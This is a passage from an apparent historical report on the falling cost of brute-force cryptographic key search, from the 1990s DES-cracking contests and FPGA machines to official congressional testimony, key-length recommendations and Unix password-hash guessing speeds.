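In 1997, Interhack's *What DESCHALL Means* put the average time to find a 64-bit key at DESCHALL's final speed at 41 years, and guessed that with Moore's law such a key would probably be found within a decade. The search took under five years, on a network that averaged about 15 times DESCHALL's final speed. Trei expected the next contest, for a 72-bit key, to take several centuries at the 2002 rate.

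The table lists the main public searches. The share of keys tried varies so much between searches that the times alone are a poor guide to what a search needs.

| Contest opened | Key | Searchers | Share of keys tried | Time | Average keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | One of two groups | just over 50% | 8 days | 850,000 |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 200 people | 47% | 31.8 hours | 4.5 million |
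| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | Goldberg, Berkeley | about a third | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| January 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | Zurich group | 58% | 13 days | 144 million |
| January 1997 | 56-bit DES | DESCHALL | 52% | about 96 days | 4.5 billion |
| January 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | distributed.net | 47% | about 270 days | 1.5 billion |
| January 1998 | 56-bit DES | distributed.net | 88% | about 40 days | 18 billion |
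| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF machine | 25% | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | EFF machine and distributed.net | 22% | 22 hours | 199 billion |
| January 1997 | 64-bit RC5 | distributed.net | 85% | 1,757 days | 104 billion |

### Machines made of programmable chips

*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* (Bond and Clayton, 2002) reviewed the machines built since EFF's and noted that there were few. One was the Transmogrifier 2a, a research computer at the University of Toronto with 32 usable programmable chips. Running a DES search in 1999, it would have needed an average of 520 days per key. Clayton's survey gives its price as about $60,000, but the slides by Bond and Clayton give $30,000 and add that the chips were free.

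In 2001, Bond and Clayton programmed a $995 development kit to test about 34 million keys a second. At that rate, finding one particular key would have taken 34 years on average. But any one of about 16,000 keys would serve their purpose, and the device compared each trial with all of them at once. With average luck it would find one in 25 hours, and in four full runs it took 5, 12, 19 and 22 hours. Desmedt had proposed this method on paper in the 1980s.

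The cheapest machine came from the universities of Bochum and Kiel in 2006. In *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA*, Kumar, Paar and colleagues reasoned that the one-time cost of designing custom chips put search machines out of reach for almost everyone except governments. They used 120 programmable chips instead, which had become cheap. Their machine tested 48 billion keys a second, finding a key in 8.7 days on average, and they estimated that it cost under $10,000 to build. Xilinx, the manufacturer, donated their chips, so this figure is what a buyer would pay, not what the team spent.

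Better code then made the search faster on the same hardware. SciEngines' news page for the machine, *COPACOBANA*, reports that the average search time fell to 7.2 days in February 2007 and 6.4 days in March. *Cryptanalysis with COPACOBANA*, by Güneysu, Kasper and colleagues, reports a measured power draw of less than 600 watts. At the March speed, trying every key would use less than 184 kilowatt-hours, so electricity adds little to the cost of a search.

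Kumar and colleagues also priced an ordinary PC, at more than $200 for about 2 million keys a second. That comes to around a billion dollar-hours per key, nearly 500 times the figure for COPACOBANA and five times Diffie and Hellman's 1977 estimate for their machine. The volunteer networks could win their contests on the least economical hardware available only because other people had already paid for it.

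### Dollar-hours on paper and in practice

The table compares the main paper designs with the machines that people built. Two of the designs have not come up earlier in this report. In 1998 Jens-Peter Kaps and Christof Paar estimated that a machine of programmable chips that found a key a day would cost $38 million. After Xilinx announced a price cut in October 2003, Quisquater and Standaert estimated in *Exhaustive Key Search of the DES* that a $12,000 machine could break DES in about 3 days. Their chip speeds imply that this is the time needed to try every key, so the table uses half that, the average time to find one.

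| Status | Design or machine | Year | Price | Average time per key | Dollar-hours per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Diffie and Hellman | 1977 | $20 million | 10 hours | 200 million |
| Paper | Workshop, million chips | for 1990 | $72 million | 9.9 hours | 710 million |
| Paper | Garon and Outerbridge | for 1995 | $1 million | 9 days | 220 million |
| Paper | Garon and Outerbridge | for 2000 | $1 million | 43 hours | 43 million |
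| Paper | Wiener | 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 3.5 million |
| Paper | Wiener | 1997 | $1 million | 35 minutes | 580,000 |
| Paper | Kaps and Paar | 1998 | $38 million | 1 day | 910 million |
| Paper | Quisquater and Standaert | after 2003 | $12,000 (chips only) | 1.5 days | 430,000 |
| Built | EFF machine, whole project | 1998 | $250,000 | 4.5 days | 27 million |
| Built | EFF machine, materials only | 1998 | $130,000 | 4.5 days | 14 million |
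| Built | Transmogrifier 2a | 1999 | $60,000 | 520 days | 750 million |
| Built | Bond and Clayton's kit, one particular key | 2001 | $995 | 34 years | 300 million |
| Built | COPACOBANA | 2006 | $10,000 | 8.7 days | 2.1 million |
| Built | COPACOBANA, faster code | 2007 | $10,000 | 6.4 days | 1.5 million |

### Scoring the paper designs

The machine that EFF switched on less than a year after Wiener's 1997 estimate cost about 46 times as much per key as he had estimated. However, EFF's total includes design, which Wiener left out. On materials alone, the ratio falls to 24.

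That remaining factor comes from two differences of roughly equal size. EFF's materials cost about $85 per chip, including boards, power supplies and everything else, against about $17 in Wiener's design. Each EFF chip tested 60 million keys a second, where Wiener had assumed 300 million. Wiener's price depended on buying 57,600 chips, and EFF bought about 1,500. EFF also chose a simple layout that takes sixteen clock ticks per key, which Bond and Clayton considered easier to get right than the assembly-line layout in Wiener's design. EFF acknowledged that spending more on design would have produced cheaper or faster chips.

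Wiener had warned that one-time costs made the smaller versions of his machine a poor buy unless somebody built several, so the EFF machine doesn't refute his figure. It does show that anyone starting with a quarter of a million dollars could not build at his price. The same was true at around $10,000. His 1997 table has a machine at that price finding a key in 2.5 days, but nine years later COPACOBANA, which cost about the same, needed 8.7 days.

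Quisquater and Standaert's estimate went wrong in a very similar way, and the cause is easy to identify because COPACOBANA used the same chip. They had priced it at $12. Kumar and colleagues noted that Xilinx charged $12 only on orders above 250,000 chips, and that the price in small quantities was about $50. A $12,000 machine needs only a thousand chips. COPACOBANA cost nearly five times as much per key as Quisquater and Standaert had estimated, even though its chips ran faster than they had assumed. Durrell Hillis had raised the same objection to Diffie and Hellman's $10 chip price in 1976.

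Paper designs could also be far too expensive. Kaps and Paar's 1998 cost figure is more than 30 times that of the EFF machine from the same year, because they priced programmable chips. It is over 400 times that of the machine Paar helped build eight years later.

Garon and Outerbridge's forecast came closest to the EFF machine, although Wiener's 1993 design had seemed to refute it. They expected 43 million dollar-hours per key in 2000, and EFF achieved 27 million in 1998. The 1976 workshop's forecast also does surprisingly well, although its million-chip machine for 1990 looks far too pessimistic at about 200 times the cost per key of Wiener's design. If we halve that machine's 710 million dollar-hours every 18 months, we reach 18 million in 1998, which is between EFF's cost for materials and its cost for the whole project.

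The workshop arguably deserves little credit for this match. It was pricing a machine with a million chips, and an order of that size should have brought the cost per key well below what a small charity could achieve.

Diffie and Hellman's trend did worst. Their tenfold fall every five years implied 2 million dollar-hours by 1987, but no publicly known machine reached that level until COPACOBANA, 19 years later. By 1998 the trend gives about 13,000 dollar-hours, and the EFF machine needed more than 2,000 times that. Their optimistic starting price explains only part of the error. Even Walter Tuchman's more cautious 4.8 billion dollar-hours for 1981, halved every 18 months, gives a 1998 figure about one-fifteenth of EFF's.

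Jueneman's forecasts, built on a similar trend, missed by similar margins. He forecast a cost of 500,000 dollar-hours for 1985, a third of COPACOBANA's best figure in 2007.

### Machines that nobody announced

This comparison covers only publicly known machines, and the agencies with the most reason to build a search machine had little reason to announce it. Clayton called EFF's the first hardware design that anyone had acknowledged building and running, and added that people expected major governments to have had such systems for years. EFF guessed that the NSA was on its fourth or fifth generation of machines, with suitcase-sized units that broke DES in under a day and central ones that needed seconds. Its only support for this guess was the agency's budget and mission, and a joke that if a civil liberties group could build a machine for $200,000, governments could probably do it for under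 a million.

A public machine therefore shows that a search was possible by a certain date at a certain price, but not how much earlier or more cheaply somebody else had done it. EFF said that machines similar to its own could have existed five or ten years before, only slower or more expensive. The date of 1998 reflects when a group with a political motive raised the money. For the same reason, nobody can check the workshop's claim that no machine of its kind could operate before 1990.

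Because agencies keep their machines secret, the known prices are probably too high. A large agency could order chips by the hundred thousand, as Wiener's figures assumed, but neither EFF nor the COPACOBANA team could. EFF put a "ridiculously high upper bound" of $40 million on a half-hour version of its machine with 333,000 chips, or about 20 million dollar-hours. It added that anyone building on that scale should use a new design, and that the resulting system would be much cheaper.

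### How fast the cost fell

Over the eight years between the two best-documented machines, EFF's and COPACOBANA, the cost per key fell from 27 million to 2.1 million dollar-hours. That is a factor of 13, or a halving about every 2.2 years. If the cost had halved every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed, it would have fallen by a factor of 40.

COPACOBANA's designers compared prices and saw a near-perfect match with Moore's law. The price fell 25-fold, from $250,000 to $10,000, or by half every 1.7 years. But the cheaper machine takes almost twice as long to find a key, so accounting for search time removes about half of the improvement.

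Other pairs of endpoints give very different answers.

| From | To | Fall in cost per key | Years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmogrifier 2a, 1999 | COPACOBANA, 2006 | 360-fold | 7 | 10 months |
| EFF machine, price only | COPACOBANA, price only | 25-fold | 8 | 1.7 years |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | Wiener's update, 1997 | 6-fold | 4.5 | 1.7 years |
| EFF machine, whole project | COPACOBANA, faster code, 2007 | 18-fold | 8.7 | 2.1 years |
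| EFF machine, whole project | COPACOBANA, 2006 | 13-fold | 8 | 2.2 years |
| EFF machine, materials only | COPACOBANA, 2006 | 7-fold | 8 | 2.9 years |
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | EFF machine, whole project | 7-fold | 21 | 7.3 years |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | COPACOBANA, 2006 | 1.7-fold | 13 | 17 years |

The fastest fall, from the Transmogrifier to COPACOBANA, reflects both better chips and a better-suited machine, because the Transmogrifier was a general research computer that nobody had tried to make cheap for key search. The two slowest rows start from a price estimated on paper and end at the price of a real machine, which hides most of the progress made in between. Among the rows that compare purpose-built machines, I trust the 2.9-year figure most, since both prices leave out design. It still compares custom chips with programmable ones, and a custom machine ordered in bulk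 in 2006 would have been cheaper per key.

The latest published price continues the fall, but it is for recovering a key with precomputed tables rather than by a full search. In January 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response division, released a large set of these tables for an obsolete login protocol that relies on DES. It said that defenders and researchers can use them to recover a key in under 12 hours on consumer hardware costing less than $600. Mishcon de Reya's *Legacy authentication protocol puts entire networks at risk* (2026) repeats both figures. Their product is at most 7,200 dollar-hours, about 290 times below the figure for COPACOBANA in 2006, which would mean a halving time of 2.4 years.

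The agreement with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Mandiant had already done most of the computing on Google's cloud, and the $600 pays only for looking up an answer in the results. Hellman described this approach in 1980, and Quisquater and Standaert estimated that after one preparatory computation about as large as a full search, a single $12 chip could find a DES key in half an hour. The price of a fresh search in 2026 would have to include the preparation, and Mandiant's announcement does not give that cost.

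## Key-length advice and government statements

By the mid-1990s the cost of key search had become a political issue. Software companies wanted the 40-bit limit on exported encryption lifted, while the FBI and the NSA wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages. Both sides told Congress how long a search would take. We can check those estimates too against machines built later, and many of the errors had different causes from those in the paper designs.

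### The 1996 report

Matt Blaze and colleagues wrote their report after a one-day meeting in Chicago in November 1995, with support from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. His co-authors were Diffie, Ronald Rivest, Bruce Schneier, Tsutomu Shimomura, Eric Thompson and Wiener. Thompson's company, AccessData, recovered keys for clients including the FBI.

They sorted attackers by the hardware they could afford. Casual attackers would use spare time on ordinary computers, which are poor value for key search because the buyer also pays for disks, memory and video controllers. A small business could afford programmable chips, and a $200 chip tested 30 million DES keys a second. Large companies and governments could order custom chips that cost $10 each and tested 200 million keys a second. Their search times imply that they doubled both chip prices to cover the rest of the machine.

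| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Average time for a DES key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Almost nothing | Spare computer time | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Casual hacker | $400 | Programmable chip | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Programmable chips | 19 days | 60 bits |
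| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Programmable chips | 13 hours | 70 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

These times work out at about 130 million dollar-hours per key for programmable chips and 1 million for custom ones.

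The advice follows from the last rows of the table. A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a DES key, so the six-minute search would take six years and the twelve-second search about 70 days. Even the intelligence agency would then recover only five keys a year, at $19 million each. Adding 14 bits for twenty years of Moore's law gives 89, and the authors recommended at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret until about 2016. They added that a cautious designer might use keys two or three times as long, in case there was a shortcut for breaking the cipher.

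They also applied the rule backwards and found that a 75-bit key in 1995 corresponded to a 61-bit key in 1975, when the Bureau proposed DES. The five bits beyond DES's 56 would have raised the price of Diffie and Hellman's $20 million machine to $640 million, which the authors thought was just out of reach.

### Scoring the forecast for 2006

The report contains one forecast with a date, a budget and a search time. Blaze and colleagues expected that in ten years $10,000 of programmable chips would find a DES key in less than a week. Halving 556 days every 18 months for ten years gives 5.5 days. COPACOBANA, which cost about $10,000 in 2006, took 8.7 days on average, and better code cut that to 6.4 days in March 2007, so the forecast date was about a year too early.

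The report's starting figure was less accurate than its forecast. Clayton thought the report's numbers for programmable chips looked optimistic, and Goldberg and Wagner's measurements support him. Their figure of $45,000 in chips to find one key a year is about three times the report's cost. At that rate, a $10,000 machine in 1996 would have needed four and a half years to find a key instead of the report's 18 months.

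If Goldberg and Wagner were right, the cost of searching with programmable chips fell about 190-fold between 1996 and 2006, halving every 16 months. The report used too low a starting price and slightly too slow a decline, and the two errors partly cancelled. Clayton noted that the starting error changes the recommended key length by only a couple of bits, which hardly matters when choosing a key.

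The custom-chip figures were less accurate. In 1998, EFF's materials alone cost 14 times as much per key as the report's figure for 1995. The same reasons explain the gap between EFF's machine and Wiener's design.

The report underestimated the speed of ordinary computers. It described a programmable chip as a thousand times faster than a PC, which puts the PC at about 30,000 keys a second. In 1997 the computers in DESCHALL averaged roughly half a million keys a second each. The report's table rates a DES search on spare computer time as infeasible. That was true for one hacker, but DESCHALL's volunteers completed a search 17 months after the report appeared.

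### The rebuttal attributed to the NSA

In June 1996 an unsigned four-page document attacking these estimates circulated in Congress. Blaze and Diffie answered it on 18 July and said they had heard it came from the NSA. According to the document, research and development for a first machine typically costs about $10 million, connections between chips slow a large machine down, heat limits its size, and the fastest designs could not move data in and out quickly enough. The anonymous writers also said their custom chips typically cost $1,000 each instead of $10.

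Blaze and Diffie replied that most of these limits apply to general-purpose supercomputers. The parts of a search machine don't exchange data, so they don't need to be in the same city. Thompson was already building machines this way. The $10 chip price came from a manufacturer's quote for Wiener's 1993 design.

Later machines support Blaze and Diffie's argument that connections, data and heat are not serious obstacles to brute-force search. One ordinary PC controlled EFF's 1,500 chips, DESCHALL's server handled 10,000 machines over a telephone-speed line, and COPACOBANA drew less than 600 watts. However, the $300 million machine in the report would need about 15 million chips, 10,000 times as many as EFF used, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

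Both sides were wrong about chip prices. EFF spent about $85 a chip on materials, and its chips were less than a third as fast as those in the report. It therefore paid about $1.40 for each million keys a second, against 10 cents in the report. If the agency's $1,000 chip were as fast as the report's, it would have cost $5 for each million keys a second. EFF's cost was proportionally closer to the agency's figure than to the report's. This comparison is somewhat biased in the agency's favor, because EFF placed a very small order and the agency's document did not give a speed for the $1,000 chip.

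The point about development costs had merit, although $10 million was far more than the $80,000 that EFF budgeted for design and testing. Kelly (2006), in *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, estimated that a custom chip would cost more than $1 million to produce and concluded that programmable chips were the better buy for an average attacker.

The document also objected that the report treated every cipher as equally quick to test. Blaze and colleagues had estimated that differences between ciphers change the effective key length by no more than about eight bits, but that is still a factor of 256 in search effort. By Clayton's account, Goldberg and Wagner concluded that ordinary software was the best way to search for RC4 keys. The report's 40-bit examples used RC4, so its figures for programmable chips were a poor guide for those examples.

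The document based its own estimate on a Cray T3D, a $30 million supercomputer with 1,024 processors, which would search 56-bit keys in under 453 days. Blaze and Diffie called this a curious choice because their report had already described general-purpose computers as uneconomical for the job. At EFF's cost per key, $30 million of hardware would try every DES key in under two hours.

### What officials told Congress

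In March 1997 the NSA's deputy director gave a House subcommittee estimates of how long brute-force key searches would take. Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell*, based them on Goldberg's search for a 40-bit key, in which 250 workstations tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, he calculated, a 56-bit key would take 41 years on average, a 64-bit key 11,000 years, and a 128-bit key 13 trillion times the age of the universe. He also gave times for finding the key a third of the way through the search, as Goldberg had, including 7,000 years for a 64-bit key.

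The table is correct for 250 workstations, but the text around it contains an arithmetic error. Crowell imagined that each of Berkeley's 29,634 students had 250 workstations, and wrote that they would still need 100 billion times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key. Dividing his average of 13 trillion for 250 workstations by 29,634 gives about 440 million. His later figure of 12 million for all 260 million personal computers in the world is correct, but it is inconsistent with the 100 billion. The error does not affect his conclusion that a 128-bit key is out of reach.

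#### Seven thousand years

Three months later the error was more serious. On 26 June, Crowell and Louis Freeh, the FBI director, testified in closed session to the House Committee on International Relations. EFF reprinted extracts from the censored transcript. Freeh said that thousands of computers working for four months might decrypt one message, and that the FBI had neither the technology nor the "brute force capability" to do better. Crowell said the DESCHALL search, which had ended the week before, had taken 78,000 computers 96 days. He said "that same effort" would have taken 7,000 years to break a 64-bit key.

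Crowell's figure was about a hundred times too high. A 64-bit key has eight more bits than a DES key, so the same computers would need 256 times as long, or about 67 years instead of 96 days. Interhack, using DESCHALL's faster final speed, put the average at 41 years.

The 7,000-year figure almost certainly came from his March table. In June he also said that finding a 128-bit key would take 8.6 trillion times the age of the universe. The March assumptions give exactly 8.6 trillion if the key is found a third of the way through the search, rounded to 9 trillion in the table. He appears to have applied results for 250 workstations to a search by tens of thousands of computers.

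Later in the hearing, Freeh asked how long it would take to break one message if he had $3 million for a Cray. Crowell again answered 7,000 years for 64 bits. The figure was less wrong here, because scaling up the 1996 document's estimate gives about 3,200 years to try every key on a $3 million Cray. But a Cray was the wrong machine for this search. At EFF's materials cost a year later, $3 million of search chips would find a 64-bit key in about 50 days on average, if the cipher was as quick to test as DES.

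#### Litt's 14,000 computers

Robert S. Litt repeated the argument for the Justice Department in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 17 March 1998 (Litt, 1998). He said that decrypting one message with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months, resources that the FBI did not have. DESCHALL had about 14,000 addresses on its busiest day, and Crowell's 78,000 was the total over the whole search, so neither is the number of computers working at a typical moment. Litt's example was also out of date. Three weeks earlier, distributed.net had found a DES key in about 40 days, and four months after his testimony, EFF's machine found one in 56 hours.

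Litt was right about the longer term when he told the senators that extending keys is far easier than increasing computer power, and that 128-bit encryption was already becoming commonplace. Faster search machines could help the FBI with DES, and perhaps with 64-bit keys, only while people still used such short keys.

### Three kinds of error, and a dispute about motive

The table shows how the size of the error depended on its cause.

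| Statement | Figure given | Better figure | Error | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaze and colleagues, 1996 | $10,000 finds a DES key in 5.5 days by 2006 | 8.7 days | 1.6-fold | Starting price and trend |
| Crowell, June 1997 | DESCHALL's effort finds a 64-bit key in 7,000 years | 67 years | About 100-fold | Arithmetic, from a mixed baseline |
| Crowell, March 1997 | 7.4 million computers need 100 billion ages of the universe for 128 bits | 440 million | About 230-fold | Arithmetic |
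| Unsigned document, 1996 | $30 million tries every DES key in 453 days | Under 2 hours | About 6,000-fold | Wrong hardware |

The 5.5 days in the first row is calculated from the report's doubling rule, because the report gives only "less than a week". The last row assumes that 453 days was the time to try every key. If it was the average search time, the error doubles.

Listeners could have caught the arithmetic errors with a calculator, but the wrong choice of hardware was harder to notice, because every number in Litt's example could be roughly true and still mislead. EFF wrote of the testimony in general that some of it might be literally accurate, but that all the official estimates assumed general-purpose computers, and that officials knew this was the wrong way to search for DES keys.

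EFF went further and said the officials were lying, incompetent or both. It called the charge of deliberate deception speculation and acknowledged that the officials might have been protecting classified work. The charge has some support. If the NSA did write the 1996 document, the agency had been discussing the price of custom search chips a year before Crowell based his answer to Freeh on a Cray.

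Carelessness would explain the 7,000-year figure as well as deception would. Crowell had printed the assumptions behind it under his March table, where anyone could check them, which would be odd if he was planning to deceive. The censor also blacked out parts of the June transcript, including a passage just before Crowell's account of DESCHALL. The public record does not settle whether he meant to mislead.

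According to EFF, after the closed hearing the committee replaced a bill to remove export controls with one meant to have the opposite effect. The published extracts don't show how much the search times influenced the members.

### Key-length tables

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, Lenstra and Verheul (1999) assumed that DES had been secure enough for commercial use until 1982, five years after its introduction, and asked what key size would offer the same protection in later years. This let them avoid guessing who the attacker is and how much money he has.

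Their calculation assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a factor of about 100 in ten years, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, in line with US gross national product. An attacker therefore becomes about 200 times as powerful each decade, and keys must grow by about 7.6 bits per decade to keep pace. The calculation also assumes no important new shortcuts against ordinary ciphers. For 2026 it gives a key length of 90 bits. Breaking a key of that length in one day would take about $840 million in equipment.

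Lenstra's later formula, which uses 1982 as its benchmark, leaves out the growth in budgets and so gives shorter keys. He called the 1996 advice of 90 bits conservative and said readers could follow it without hesitation.

NIST issued its own table in its 2005 guidance on key management. The table has only a few steps, which match the strengths of widely used algorithms. NIST accepted 80 bits of protection until 2010, 112 bits until 2030, and 128 bits after that. It later let most uses of 80-bit protection continue until the end of 2013.

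| Protection needed in | Blaze and colleagues | Lenstra and Verheul | Lenstra's later formula | NIST, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | 78 bits | 75 bits | 80 bits |
| 2016 | 90 bits | 83 bits | 79 bits | 112 bits |
| 2026 | – | 90 bits | 85 bits | 112 bits |
| 2040 | – | 101 bits | 95 bits | 128 bits |

The key lengths for 2016 in the first three columns differ by up to 11 bits, or a factor of more than 2,000 in the attacker's work. All three columns use the same version of Moore's law, but Blaze and colleagues started from an intelligence agency with $300 million, while Lenstra and Verheul started from what businesses had accepted in 1982. Lenstra invited readers who disagreed with that date to change it. Someone who thought DES was still adequate in 1990 could make every date eight years later, which shortens the key required in a given year by about five bits.

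The published machines suggest these tables were conservative. Lenstra put the cost of breaking DES in 1982 at 40 million dollar-days, or 960 million dollar-hours. Halving that every 18 months gives about 15,000 dollar-hours by 2006, but COPACOBANA needed about 140 times as much. An attacker paying COPACOBANA's prices could therefore break keys about seven bits shorter than the tables assumed, although an agency that ordered custom chips in bulk would have been closer to the assumption.

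Public contests also lagged behind the tables. Contestants found the 64-bit RC5 key in 2002, a year for which Lenstra and Verheul recommended 72 bits. No cipher search has come close to 90 bits, so Bitcoin mining, covered in the next section, is a better comparison at that scale.

The margin in the official table is much larger. NIST's 112 bits for 2026 exceeds Lenstra and Verheul's figure by 22 bits, so exhaustive search would take about four million times as much computation. An error of a few months in the doubling time makes no practical difference at that margin. Lenstra and Verheul were uneasy about the attention their numbers might attract, because in their experience cryptography almost always fails through a design error elsewhere in the system.

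### How long DES stayed in use

DES remained a standard despite good advice on key lengths. According to Leech and Chinworth's *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (2001), NIST or its predecessor reaffirmed the cipher in 1983, 1988 and December 1993. The 1993 review came four months after Wiener presented his $1 million design. It extended DES to 1998 and announced that NIST intended to replace it afterwards. In 1999 NIST approved a revised standard that provided for Triple DES.

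Leech and Chinworth cite a government estimate that by then two US payment networks, Fedwire and the Clearing House Interbank Payment System, used DES to protect more than 350,000 messages a day, worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion. A network of that size is slow to convert because both ends of a connection have to change ciphers together.

EFF had hoped that a working machine would persuade people who were not convinced by Wiener's paper. Eight years after the machine first broke a DES key, Kelly found that many applications still relied on DES and that designers were still adding it to new ones. The US government had approved DES for unclassified use until 19 May 2007. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had discouraged its use for years, and Kelly asked why people weren't following that advice.

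His main explanation was that new systems had to work with the many old ones that supported only DES. Early software for private network connections had also made DES the default, because stronger ciphers noticeably slowed the PCs of the time. Some people also did not know that DES was no longer safe. A better forecast of search costs would help only with this last problem.

Kelly's own forecast was close, partly because he made a mistake with the dates. He took EFF's $250,000, halved it every 18 months, and estimated that an equivalent machine would cost $15,625 at the beginning of 2006. That is about 1.7 million dollar-hours per key, close to COPACOBANA's 2.1 million. But he applied only one halving between mid-2003 and the beginning of 2006, and his rule would have reached $15,625 a year earlier. Without the mistake he would have estimated just under $10,000, which works out to about half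 of COPACOBANA's cost per key. He had warned that the figure was good only to within a factor of two.

DES kept its official approval for eleven years after the 1996 report. NIST allowed new encryption with Triple DES until the end of 2023. Some networks still used a login protocol based on single DES in January 2026, when Mandiant released its tables for finding the keys.

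## Password guessing and Bitcoin mining

Searches for DES keys were rare events, organised for a prize or to make a political point, but password guessing and Bitcoin mining go on every day. Password guessers look for the input behind a stolen hash, and Bitcoin miners look for any input whose hash is small enough to earn them new coins. The published speeds of these searches cover a longer period than those of the DES machines. They also cover two situations that did not arise with DES, in which the defender can make each guess take more computation or the search pays for itself.

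### Passwords on early Unix

Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories, stored a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson (1979) measured how quickly an attacker could guess passwords. A PDP-11/70 minicomputer took 1.25 milliseconds to test one guess against the first Unix hash, or 800 guesses a second. At that rate, trying every password of six lower-case letters would take 107 hours, and trying every password of six printable characters would take 29 years.

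They also studied 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely. The table adds up their search times.

| What the search covered | Machine time | Share of passwords found |
|---|---|---|
| A dictionary of about 250,000 words | 5 minutes | About a third |
| Word lists and short strings, up to five letters | About 14 hours | At least 68% |
| The same, plus all strings of six lower-case letters | About 121 hours | 86% |

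The attack found a third of the passwords in the first five minutes and at most another 18 percentage points in the last 107 hours. In a search for a random key, by contrast, the chance of success rises in proportion to the number of keys tried.

Morris and Thompson made three changes in response. They replaced the hash with one that ran DES 25 times, because DES was slow in software. They added a salt, a random 12-bit number that the computer mixes into each password before hashing. With 4,096 possible salts, a guesser with a large collection of hashes had to do up to 4,096 times as much work. They also altered DES slightly so that nobody could use commercial DES chips, which would have made guessing about a thousand times faster. An attacker could still have a special chip built, but Morris and Thompson expected that to be very expensive. They considered a user who picked a good password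 "very safe indeed".

### How the new hash aged

Each guess against the 1979 design took a fixed amount of computation, so the design's safety depended on how fast computers improved. In December 1988 Barry Shein of Encore, a computer maker, tried to estimate its safety margin in an online post, *Yet Another useful paper*. He wrote that even fast processors did not seem able to reach 1,000 DES encryptions a second, but he assumed 20,000. At that rate, trying every eight-character password from a set of 100 characters would take almost 16,000 years.

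David Feldmeier and Philip Karn were less reassuring a year later in *UNIX Password Security: Ten Years Later*. They found that guesses per second per dollar had risen by five orders of magnitude in a decade, doubling about every seven months. They concluded that the most important remedy was to make passwords less predictable.

The rates below come from Provos (2023), *Bcrypt at 25*, except the 1977 figure, which is from his earlier paper with David Mazières. The last column is for bcrypt, their replacement hash.

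| Year | Hardware | Guesses per second, 1979 hash | Guesses per second, bcrypt at cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | VAX-11/780 minicomputer | 3.6 | – |
| 1988 | VAX 8600 | 45 | – |
| 1999 | Computer running improved software | 214,000 | 62.5 |
| 2018 | Machine with graphics cards | 1.7 billion | 47,200 |
| 2022 | One graphics card | 6.3 billion | 184,000 |

Guessing speeds passed Shein's generous allowance after about a decade. By 2022 a single gaming card could make 315,000 times as many guesses a second as he had allowed, and could finish his 16,000-year search in 18 days. Provos calculated that guessing speed had tripled every two years since 1988, well ahead of Moore's law. His figures compare whole machines without adjusting for price. Because a VAX was far more expensive than a gaming card, they understate the fall in the cost of guessing.

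Guessing speed rose about 4,800-fold between 1988 and 1999, compared with the roughly 160-fold increase that Moore's law would have given. Much of the difference came from software. *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (Provos and Mazières, 1999) credits Eli Biham with a way of computing many DES encryptions side by side, which removed the step that had made DES slow on ordinary processors. Morris and Thompson had picked DES because it was slow for everyone. Biham's method made it faster for attackers, who compute many hashes, but not for defenders, who need only one hash per login.

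Special hardware would have widened the gap further. Provos and Mazières estimated that a machine comparable to EFF's DES cracker could try every eight-character password against one of these hashes in 22 days, while the fastest processor they had would have needed 875 years. Morris and Thompson had expected such hardware to be very expensive, but EFF's whole project cost less than $250,000.

### A hash whose cost can rise

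Bcrypt lets the administrator choose how much work each hash takes by setting a number called the cost. Raising the cost by one doubles the work. The OpenBSD operating system adopted bcrypt in 1997, and by 1999 its default cost was 6 for ordinary users and 8 for the administrator account, so each guess at the administrator's password took four times as long to test. The hash should take about as long as users will tolerate waiting to log in, such as one second, and administrators should raise the cost as computers get faster.

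Provos and Mazières expected this to keep passwords secure well into the future. The design resisted faster hardware, partly because it relies on operations that ordinary processors do well. From 1999 to 2022, guessing became about 29,000 times as fast against the old hash but only 2,900 times as fast against bcrypt with its work factor held fixed. The guessing rate against bcrypt doubled every two years.

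Administrators did not raise the cost enough to cancel that gain, which would have taken 11 or 12 steps. Hive Systems' *Are Your Passwords in the Green?* (2026), a security company's annual survey, gives 10 as OpenBSD's current default and up to 12 for other common software. Raising the cost from 6 to 10 multiplies the work by 16, and raising it from 6 to 12 multiplies the work by 64. A guesser with a 2022 graphics card is therefore still 50 to 180 times better off than one with a 1999 computer.

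Default settings for password hashing already lagged behind guessing speeds in 2012. Openwall (2012), an open-source security project, reported that guessing had become 50 to 200 times as fast per processor since 1999, and that default settings tended to require little computation per guess because the same software also had to run on slow machines. It also reported that guessing speeds were rising faster than the speed of checking a single password. A server that checks one password at a time cannot use all the parallel hardware that helps a guesser, so no setting fully protects it.

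Newer hashes address this by requiring a lot of memory for each guess, which makes running thousands of guesses at once expensive. But many companies never even adopted bcrypt. When intruders stole about 117 million password hashes from LinkedIn in 2012, the company was using SHA-1, a fast general-purpose hash. In 2018 one machine could test 14.6 billion SHA-1 guesses a second, about 300,000 times its rate for bcrypt at cost 5. Provos, who had thought password hashing was a solved problem, now blames incentives and the cost of adopting security technology.

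#### Rates in 2025 and 2026

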